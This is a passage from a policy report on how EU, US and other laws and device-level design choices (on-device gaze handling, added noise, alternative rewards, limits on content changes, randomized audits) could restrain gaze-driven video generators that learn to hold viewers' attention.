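Children under 13 have stronger protection. Under the federal children's privacy rule, a company needs a parent's consent before it collects a child's personal information, including video, if its app is aimed at children under 13 or it knows the user is under 13. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission added biometric identifiers, such as iris patterns and facial templates, to the rule's definition of personal information. It had also proposed limits on using some data to prompt children to stay online, but left them out of the final version. The rule therefore wouldn't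 stop an app that has a parent's consent from using a child's gaze to hold the child's attention.

### Manipulation and emotion under the AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

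The man hears the pan crash, so the sound isn't subliminal, but he doesn't know that his own glance set it off. A regulator could reasonably call that manipulative. The company would have a weak defence if it replied that nobody chose the trick because the software learned by itself that crashes brought him back. Both bans cover systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the objective, and under the Act's preamble the company need not have intended the harm.

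The requirement of significant harm is much harder to meet. An extra half hour of a programme about a dog wouldn't meet it. Losing hours of sleep night after night might, since the preamble includes harm that builds up over time. But the regulator would need evidence that the app was likely to cause that harm, and no known study has followed the users of such a loop. Experiments on feeds wouldn't help much, because the average effects on mood were small.

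The ban on exploiting weaknesses is easier to apply to children because it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The Commission's non-binding guidelines give the example of a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. An app that learned which noises brought a six-year-old back to the screen would look rather similar. An app that kept replaying a clip to a woman with dementia because she had forgotten seeing it might also fall under the ban, but the harm would be harder to prove.

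The AI Act also regulates emotion recognition, meaning software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. For this purpose the data need not identify anyone, so gaze data qualifies. Whether attention is an emotion is debatable. The Act's preamble counts excitement and amusement as emotions but not tiredness. The Commission's guidelines list inferring students' interest and attention as an example of banned emotion recognition, but allow a school to use eye tracking to catch cheating in an online exam.

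If attention counts, the company has had to tell viewers about the inference since August 2026. It could still make the inference, because the ban covers only workplaces and education. A university that tracked students' engagement with the DFKI reading system might therefore face stricter limits than a company that did the same to people at home.

### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms must assess and reduce the risks they pose to users. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. According to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), the Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". It also found that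 TikTok had not properly assessed the harm to minors and vulnerable adults, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026).

Another preliminary finding, in November, dealt more directly with what the feed is optimized for. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials described the finding as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. If it stands, a large platform would struggle to defend recommendations based on dwell time measured by gaze. TikTok rejects both findings, and the Commission has not made a final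 decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue.

The TikTok case wouldn't bind the cookery app, though. The DSA's platform rules apply to services that store users' material and spread it to the public, and the duties in the case start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A feed of generated clips that people share would be a platform, but a generator that makes a private programme for one man probably wouldn't be, even though it could track his attention far more closely than TikTok does.

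### The Digital Fairness Act and its off switch

Consumer law has a wider reach because it applies to any company that deals with the public. EU rules already prohibit unfair practices that distort consumers' decisions. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing them with a Digital Fairness Act, which would also ban every trader from using manipulative interfaces, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Breaches could cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposal still needs approval from Parliament and the member states, and the act would apply a year after entering into force.

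It would also make clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The company could then be liable for distorting the man's decision to keep watching, even if he never bought anything.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI, and explains that companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Gaze-driven editing might count as one of these AI interactions. The Commission considered but rejected turning such features off by default for everyone, partly because doing so could disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

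Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners. She notes that 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. The figure covers only supporters of EU action, so it is weak evidence of what the public wants. Optional limits did reduce use in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, but participants knew which apps they were limiting. A switch is of little use to the man with the tablet unless he knows that his gaze is changing the programme.

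A switch also wouldn't affect a generator that the company had already tuned on volunteers' gaze. Privacy law would do little for that generator's users, because the app wouldn't need to track them, so only rules about the design itself would apply.

### Feeds, juries and free speech

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Both laws define these as feeds that use information about the viewer to select media "generated or shared by users." Clips that the company makes itself appear to fall outside the definition, even if they are personalized.

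NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand but blocked a rule on displaying the number of likes. The larger constitutional question is open. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, but it did not rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave. A gaze-driven content loop also responds to behaviour, but it makes the videos it shows, and the court has long protected films and video games as speech, so a company running one would have a serious free-speech argument.

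Lawsuits over harm may be a bigger threat. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). She said she had become addicted as a child, and the jury awarded her $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The judge upheld the verdict in June, and both companies had appealed by July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

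A focus on design matters because Section 230, an American law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of other people's content, and a claim about autoplay doesn't depend on what any video contains. Because the cookery app creates its own videos, it could escape the feed laws, but it might also lack Section 230 protection and so be easier to sue than TikTok. One verdict doesn't bind other courts, however, and each plaintiff would have to prove that the app caused the harm.

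### Age limits

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would set the minimum age for an independent account on social networks and video-sharing platforms at 15. Parents could open restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds and could shorten, but not extend, the one-hour daily limit, as Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. Platforms would also have to avoid designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026).

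The proposal also covers AI companions and general chatbots, but the cookery app may fit none of its categories. It may not count as a video-sharing platform, because EU law defines one as a platform that shows videos to the public without having editorial responsibility for them. Letting the cook chat with the viewer might make him an AI companion and so make the company subject to the Act.

Australia's age limit of 16, in force since December 2025, has the same gap because it covers only services meant for social interaction between users. China's rules come closer to covering the app. Since 2022 they have prohibited recommendation algorithms that lead users of any age into addiction, and they define these algorithms to include ones that generate content. Separate rules forbid products that induce addiction in minors and require many services to offer a minors' mode with time limits. Chinese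 regulators wouldn't need to decide whether the app was a social network, but they would still have to decide what counts as addiction.

### Which parts of the app are lawful

The table gives the likely position in December 2026, leaving out laws that are still proposals.

| What the app does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Measures an adult's gaze with informed consent | Permitted | Permitted |
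| Measures it secretly | Unlawful | Doubtful; depends on the state and on what the company told users |
| Uses eye movements to identify the viewer | Unlawful without explicit consent | Some states require consent |
| Edits clips for an adult who knows about it and can turn it off | Permitted | Permitted |
| Uses hidden, startling edits to hold an adult | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Tracks a child under 13 without a parent's consent | Probably unlawful | Unlawful if the app is for children or the company knows the child's age |
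| Encourages compulsive use by a child | Unlawful if significant harm is likely | Doubtful; the company risks a lawsuit |

### Proposals for stricter control

Khraishi and colleagues propose that governments designate high-risk systems, audit them and restrict them by age. Governments would first have to define which systems qualify. A definition covering any software that changes content within seconds of measuring attention would include reading tutors and therapy for stroke patients. Limiting the definition to systems rewarded for watch time would exclude those uses, but a company could avoid designation by switching to a reward that rises with watch time, such as return visits.

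An audit could get around this by testing what the software does. An inspector could feed it recordings of a steady gaze and a wandering one, then compare the resulting programmes. If the wandering gaze reliably produced louder noises and faster cuts, it would hardly matter what the reward was called. Harm would be more difficult to measure because, as Claims Journal points out, the companies hold the data that could show which features support or reduce addiction.

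Age limits are the most familiar of the three proposals, but they require checking everyone's age and do nothing for adults who struggle to stop. The European Parliament preferred to regulate design, calling in *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and for others to be off by default for minors. In *Algorithmic Addiction by Design*, Nie (2025) proposes legislation to turn attention-seeking features off by default. Nie would also use competition law to weaken the incentive behind these features, if necessary by separating social media platforms from their owners' other businesses, though separation would not affect a small company with a single app.

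Nie acknowledges the objections that regulation could amount to censorship, hold back innovation or neglect users' own responsibility. The censorship objection is strongest against rules on what a video may contain. A rule against measuring someone's gaze without asking is probably easier to defend, because a company could still show the same video to everyone.

A ban on "addictive" video would be hard to word precisely, because a good thriller also keeps people up late and researchers haven't agreed on where heavy use becomes problematic. Legislators can list easily recognized features such as autoplay, but a generator could hold attention in thousands of ways that nobody has named. A vague ban might make cautious companies drop harmless features while others carried on as before.

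Apple, Google and TikTok have argued that existing EU law already covers the harms that the Digital Fairness Act addresses, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are largely right about secret tracking, but less convincing about an app that has the viewer's consent, makes its own videos and does no harm that a regulator can prove.

Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation more than two years before the November finding, and that case concerned features that anyone can see by opening the app. The cookery app could look different to every viewer and change its methods overnight. By the time a regulator had proved that the crashing pan was manipulative, the app might be using the dog instead.

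## Design choices that limit the loop

A device maker can limit a content loop sooner than a regulator can, because it can withhold the gaze readings that an app would respond to.

### Keeping gaze inside the device

Apple's rule on eye data for its Vision Pro headset is stricter than Meta's or Google's rules for theirs. Users look at a button and tap their fingers together to press it. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the headset does not share eye input with apps, websites or Apple. Apple's *Design hover interactions for visionOS* describes how a developer gives each button two appearances, one for when the user is looking at it and one for when they aren't. The operating system switches between them outside the app, so the app never learns which one is showing. A download button can display the size of a file when someone looks at it, but can't start the download until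 they tap.

Under this rule, the cookery app could make the sleeping dog light up whenever the man looked at it, but the app would have no record that he had looked and so nothing to learn from. The rule leaves a small gap, because developers can let users scroll by looking near the edge of a page, and an app can presumably use its scroll position to guess where the user was looking.

According to Apple, visionOS 27 makes an exception for games that run on a remote computer, which sends fine detail only for the approximate region where the person is looking. In *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, an Apple engineer told the developer WhisperTheWolf that Apple reviews each streaming extension, that the extension runs separately from the game and receives only approximate gaze, and that the user must give permission at the start of every session. In *Foveated Streaming with CloudXR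 using KRVR's native PCVR streaming app*, another developer asked for summaries instead, such as how steady the gaze was or how long it stayed on a region. An engineer replied that eye input was restricted to the streaming protocol. Those summaries contain most of the information needed to calculate an attention score, so sharing them would have undone much of the rule.

The rule also blocks some good uses. In *How do you get continuous eye-gaze coordinates on visionOS?*, the developer of a communication aid for disabled people wanted the app to zoom toward where the user looked, as it does on other devices. The reply suggested head tracking, which doesn't work for people who can't move their heads.

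Meta relies more on permission. According to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), the Quest Pro deletes its eye images after processing them, but gives an app a live stream of gaze directions if the user agrees. Meta warns that it does not control how other companies' apps use, store or share this stream. Its *Developer Data Use Policy* (2026) forbids those companies to sell gaze data or use it for advertising, but lets them use it to "provide or improve the experience". The policy has no rule against tuning content to hold attention, and the cookery company could argue that waking the dog counts as improving the experience.

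On headsets that run Android, such as Samsung's Galaxy XR, an app must ask for permission to use either coarse or fine eye tracking, as Google's *Understand permissions for XR* explains. Coarse tracking is meant for animating avatars, but according to Google's *XR_ANDROID_eye_tracking* (2025), it still reports roughly where each eye points and whether it is shut. That is probably enough to detect that a viewer has looked away or dozed off. Unity's *Eye tracking and foveated rendering* notes that a game needs the fine permission even if it uses gaze only to save computation, so users can't allow that use without also giving the game precise gaze data. Google only recommends that apps ask users before storing or sending the data. Its app store rules do limit sensitive data to purposes that users would reasonably expect, and few people would expect an app to use their gaze to trigger an event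 such as a dropped pan.

Apps may be able to infer where a user looks even if a platform withholds eye-tracking data. In *EyeSpy*, Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) inferred gaze without using that data. Drawing finer detail where the user looks takes more processing, which shows up in performance readings that apps can normally see. Average errors ranged from about 1° to 4.4° on two headsets and a desktop system, which is accurate enough to tell one side of a scene from the other. Maynard and colleagues did not test the Vision Pro, although it also lets apps collect such readings. They also built detectors that reliably flagged the attack, so a platform could screen for it.

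None of these rules covers an ordinary camera. Any phone or laptop app with permission to use the camera can run its own eye tracker on the images, and a device maker can't withhold them without breaking video calls.

### Adding noise

If an app does need gaze data, the device can distort the readings before passing them on. Researchers designed most of these methods to hide who is looking but preserve what the person is looking at, so the methods are a poor defence against a content loop. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil and Huang, 2018) describes a method that protected readers' identity and gender but still let software tell what type of document they were reading.

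In *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, Aziz and Komogortsev (2025) trained a network to compress short stretches of gaze data, add random noise to the compressed version and rebuild the signal. At the strongest setting, a recognition program identified 10.5% of 105 people, down from 81.9%. The rebuilt gaze was off by about one degree, or one centimetre on a laptop screen, so it would still show that a viewer was looking at, for example, a dog in the picture.

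Stronger noise makes useful features work less well. In *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021), it raised software's error in predicting gaze position a tenth of a second ahead from 4.30° to as much as 9.50°. In *Privacy-Preserving Gaze Data Streaming in Immersive Interactive Virtual Reality* (2024), Wilson, Ibragimov and colleagues had 18 people play a game in which they destroyed targets by looking at them. Their privacy methods cut the re-identification rate from 67.3% to as low as 14.1%, but under strong random noise players destroyed fewer targets and found the game harder to use.

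A content loop would suffer less than those players, because it can average the noise away. Wilson and colleagues' stronger setting shifted each reading at random, with a standard deviation of 3°. If a headset takes 72 readings a second and the viewer looks at one spot for a second, the noise left in the average is

3° / √72 ≈ 0.35°

Smoothing, which replaces each reading with a weighted average of the most recent ones, is harder to undo. The stronger setting would delay the signal by about 0.7 seconds on average, slowing the fastest loops but hardly affecting one that reacts over several seconds.

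Adding noise to gaze data could even help a feedback loop by making people more comfortable sharing the data. In *AR Visceral Notices*, 47% of participants were comfortable sharing raw gaze data, compared with 70% to 76% when noise was added. That is reasonable if they worry about being identified, but the noisy data could still show an app what holds their attention.

### Rewarding something other than watch time

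A company can also keep the eye tracker as it is and change what the system is rewarded for. YouTube announced in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Few viewers answer, so a model predicts the ratings the others would have given.

In 2023, Khambatta and colleagues randomly assigned 6,488 people to receive recommendations based on either what they would actually choose or what they ideally wanted to choose. The second group clicked somewhat less, but felt better off and said they were more willing to pay for the service. This is encouraging, though the study did not measure actual payments.

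Facebook's results show why a company might hesitate. In late 2017 it showed fewer viral videos, and Mark Zuckerberg said this had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each daily user. In 2020 the *New York Times* reported on a trial that demoted posts users were likely to consider "bad for the world". People saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often, and the company settled for a weaker version. Another trial, in which Facebook sent people fewer notifications, turned out better for both users and the company. Use fell at first but recovered over about a year and ended higher, so stopping the trial after a month would have led to the wrong conclusion.

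Survey answers are also scarce. Suppose someone watches 30 clips a day, the app asks about one clip in a hundred, and the viewer answers a quarter of the time. That gives about one answer every 13 days, while the gaze tracker collects data throughout each viewing session. The company therefore has to predict satisfaction from behaviour, and if the prediction relies heavily on gaze, the system is in effect optimising for dwell time again. A generator trained heavily to maximise predicted satisfaction might also produce videos that score well but please nobody, so the company would need to keep checking the predictions against new survey answers.

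One advantage of asking viewers about regret the next day is that they know by then how the evening's viewing affected them. Goals set beforehand are even simpler. If a viewer asks for one programme about risotto, designers could reward the system when he finishes it and later reports that he cooked the dish, but give no reward for further viewing. But many people sit down with no goal except to relax, and they would soon tire of an app that required them to set one.

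### Limits on what the generator may change

A content loop could have fixed limits on sudden changes in loudness, cuts per minute and startling events, which would apply whatever the viewer's eyes were doing. Broadcasting already has a similar limit on flashing. In 1997 a *Pokémon* episode with rapidly flashing colours sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital. Guidelines in several countries now restrict flashing to about three times a second, and software can check a programme against them before it airs.

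No known experiment has tested such ceilings on generated media, and research on pace in children's television gives mixed support for limiting how often shots cut. A learning system would also make more use of whatever the ceilings didn't cover. For example, if it could no longer drop pans, it might end every scene on a cliffhanger.

A limit on personal detail would keep the viewer's name, history and troubles out of the generator's instructions. In the virtual pizza kitchen, adding personal details made no detectable difference to how long people stayed, so a company might lose little by adopting the limit. The better reason to adopt it is that Williams and colleagues' chatbot needed clues about its users to treat vulnerable ones differently.

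The company could also allow changes only between items. The man would then get a finished programme, and his gaze could not make the cook drop a pan halfway through. This would stop the software from changing the programme to hold him when his attention slips, but it would barely slow the learning. Comparing slow and fast editing would still take about six hours of viewing if the software could switch styles only after each ten-minute programme. To prevent this learning too, the company would have to discard the gaze record after each programme.

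### Time limits and places to stop

Limits work better when people choose them. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, the option to set limits cut use of the targeted apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. TikTok's default prompt for teenagers, which appears after an hour and which they can dismiss, barely reduced their use. They averaged 108.5 minutes a day before the prompt and 107 minutes with it, according to internal figures that became public in a 2024 lawsuit.

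Compulsory limits are not reliably more effective. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterwards. Their data covered players of all ages, which could hide a drop among minors. Alternatively, some children may have evaded the limit by using an adult's account.

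A short pause before an app opens, with a chance to back out, may reduce how often people use it. Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening apps they want to use less. Users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open these apps, and they tried to open them 37% less often in the sixth week than in the first. The study had no control group, and its participants had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down. A separate experiment by the same team suggests that the chance to back out mattered more than the delay, and that a message encouraging reflection had little effect.

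Removing autoplay has some of the best evidence. In an experiment with 76 Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues found that turning it off reduced daily viewing and session length. Hiniker and colleagues (2018) compared three versions of a video player for preschoolers in 24 homes. In all three, the children planned what they would watch. When the player automatically started another video after the plan ended, the children watched for longer and were less likely to stop by themselves, and their parents stepped in more often. Locking the player at the end did not shorten viewing compared with a version that just stopped offering videos.

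A generated programme has no natural ending unless someone sets one, and rewarding the loop for watch time favours delaying it. The simplest remedy is to fix the length before the programme starts and let the viewer ask for more. The software should also ignore gaze data from around the ending. Otherwise it could learn to show its best scene just as the viewer is about to press stop.

Kovacs and colleagues (2019) found that when HabitLab, a tool that interrupts time-wasting, reduced people's time on chosen websites and apps, their time on other sites and apps stayed level or fell. The larger problem was that people stopped using the tool. In an earlier study, the same group found that a single kind of interruption lost its effect over time. Varying the interruptions kept them effective but led more users to remove the tool.

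### A loop that serves the viewer

Eye tracking can also make it easier to look away. In *Don't Wanna Miss a Thing* (2026), Ahmed, Leung and colleagues tested a video player for people watching subtitled programmes in a language they didn't speak fluently. Twenty-four people watched short videos while questions arrived on a phone. When a viewer looked away, the player either paused until they looked back, kept unread subtitles on the screen in a stack, or switched the sound to an English voice.

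Of the three designs, pausing worked best and was the one viewers liked most. It reduced off-screen checks to 5.4%, from 27.6% with an ordinary player, and viewers scored 98% on the phone questions. Stacked subtitles helped people catch up but sometimes held back fast readers, and the sudden change of language gave viewers more to keep track of. None of the three significantly improved understanding of the videos. The benefit was that people could deal with an interruption without worrying about what they were missing. The test was short and controlled, and pauses might become irritating over a whole evening, especially when two people are watching together.

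This player and the cookery app would both respond to a man looking away. The player pauses until he looks back. But a video that pauses takes longer to finish, so a regulator who looked only at session length might mistake the helpful loop for the harmful one.

### Switching the gaze input off

Srinivasan and Elmqvist (2026) trace the design tensions in attention-aware displays to the feedback step, in which what the display shows affects the gaze it measures next. An auditor can test that step directly by cutting it. The company would choose users at random and, for several weeks, stop their gaze from reaching the software that controls the content. The camera would stay on for everyone, and users would agree to the test without knowing which group they were in. The auditor would then calculate, for each age group,

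effect of the loop = average session with gaze on − average session with gaze off

Comparing people who chose gaze control with people who refused it would not isolate its effect, because keen viewers might be more likely to accept. Assigning gaze control at random would make the groups alike on average in age, taste, loneliness and everything else, measured or not. Both groups would use the same generator in the same weeks, so a lasting difference larger than chance could explain would have to come from the gaze input.

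The auditor needs to define "off" carefully. If the software treats missing gaze data as lost attention, it might drop pans all evening, and if it makes no changes at all, the programme might just be duller. A better control, which the museum experiment lacked, is to feed the software a recording of another viewer's gaze, so that only one group's programmes respond to the person watching. The auditor should also remove anything the software has already learned from the user's own gaze, because it would otherwise keep affecting the programme after the switch.

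Age groups matter because, as with feeds, a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. But testing each group separately takes a lot of users. If sessions average 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 40, detecting a four-minute change needs about 1,600 people with gaze feedback on and 1,600 with it off in each age group. A large platform could easily find that many users, but a small company might have to run the test for months and combine many sessions from each person.

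The auditor should also count total viewing per week, since a loop might bring people back more often without lengthening any one session. Both groups should report how satisfied they are that evening and, the next day, whether they wish they had stopped sooner. If sessions get longer and satisfaction rises while regret stays level, the loop may be giving people more of what they want. If regret rises along with session length, the loop is probably keeping them watching against their wishes. Very young children and some people with dementia can't answer these questions, so the auditor would have to ask parents or carers how hard it was to stop.

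An auditor can't use the switch to test a generator that the company has already tuned on volunteers' gaze. The auditor would instead need to randomly assign people to the tuned generator or an earlier version, much as Meta did when it tested AdLlama on its advertisers.
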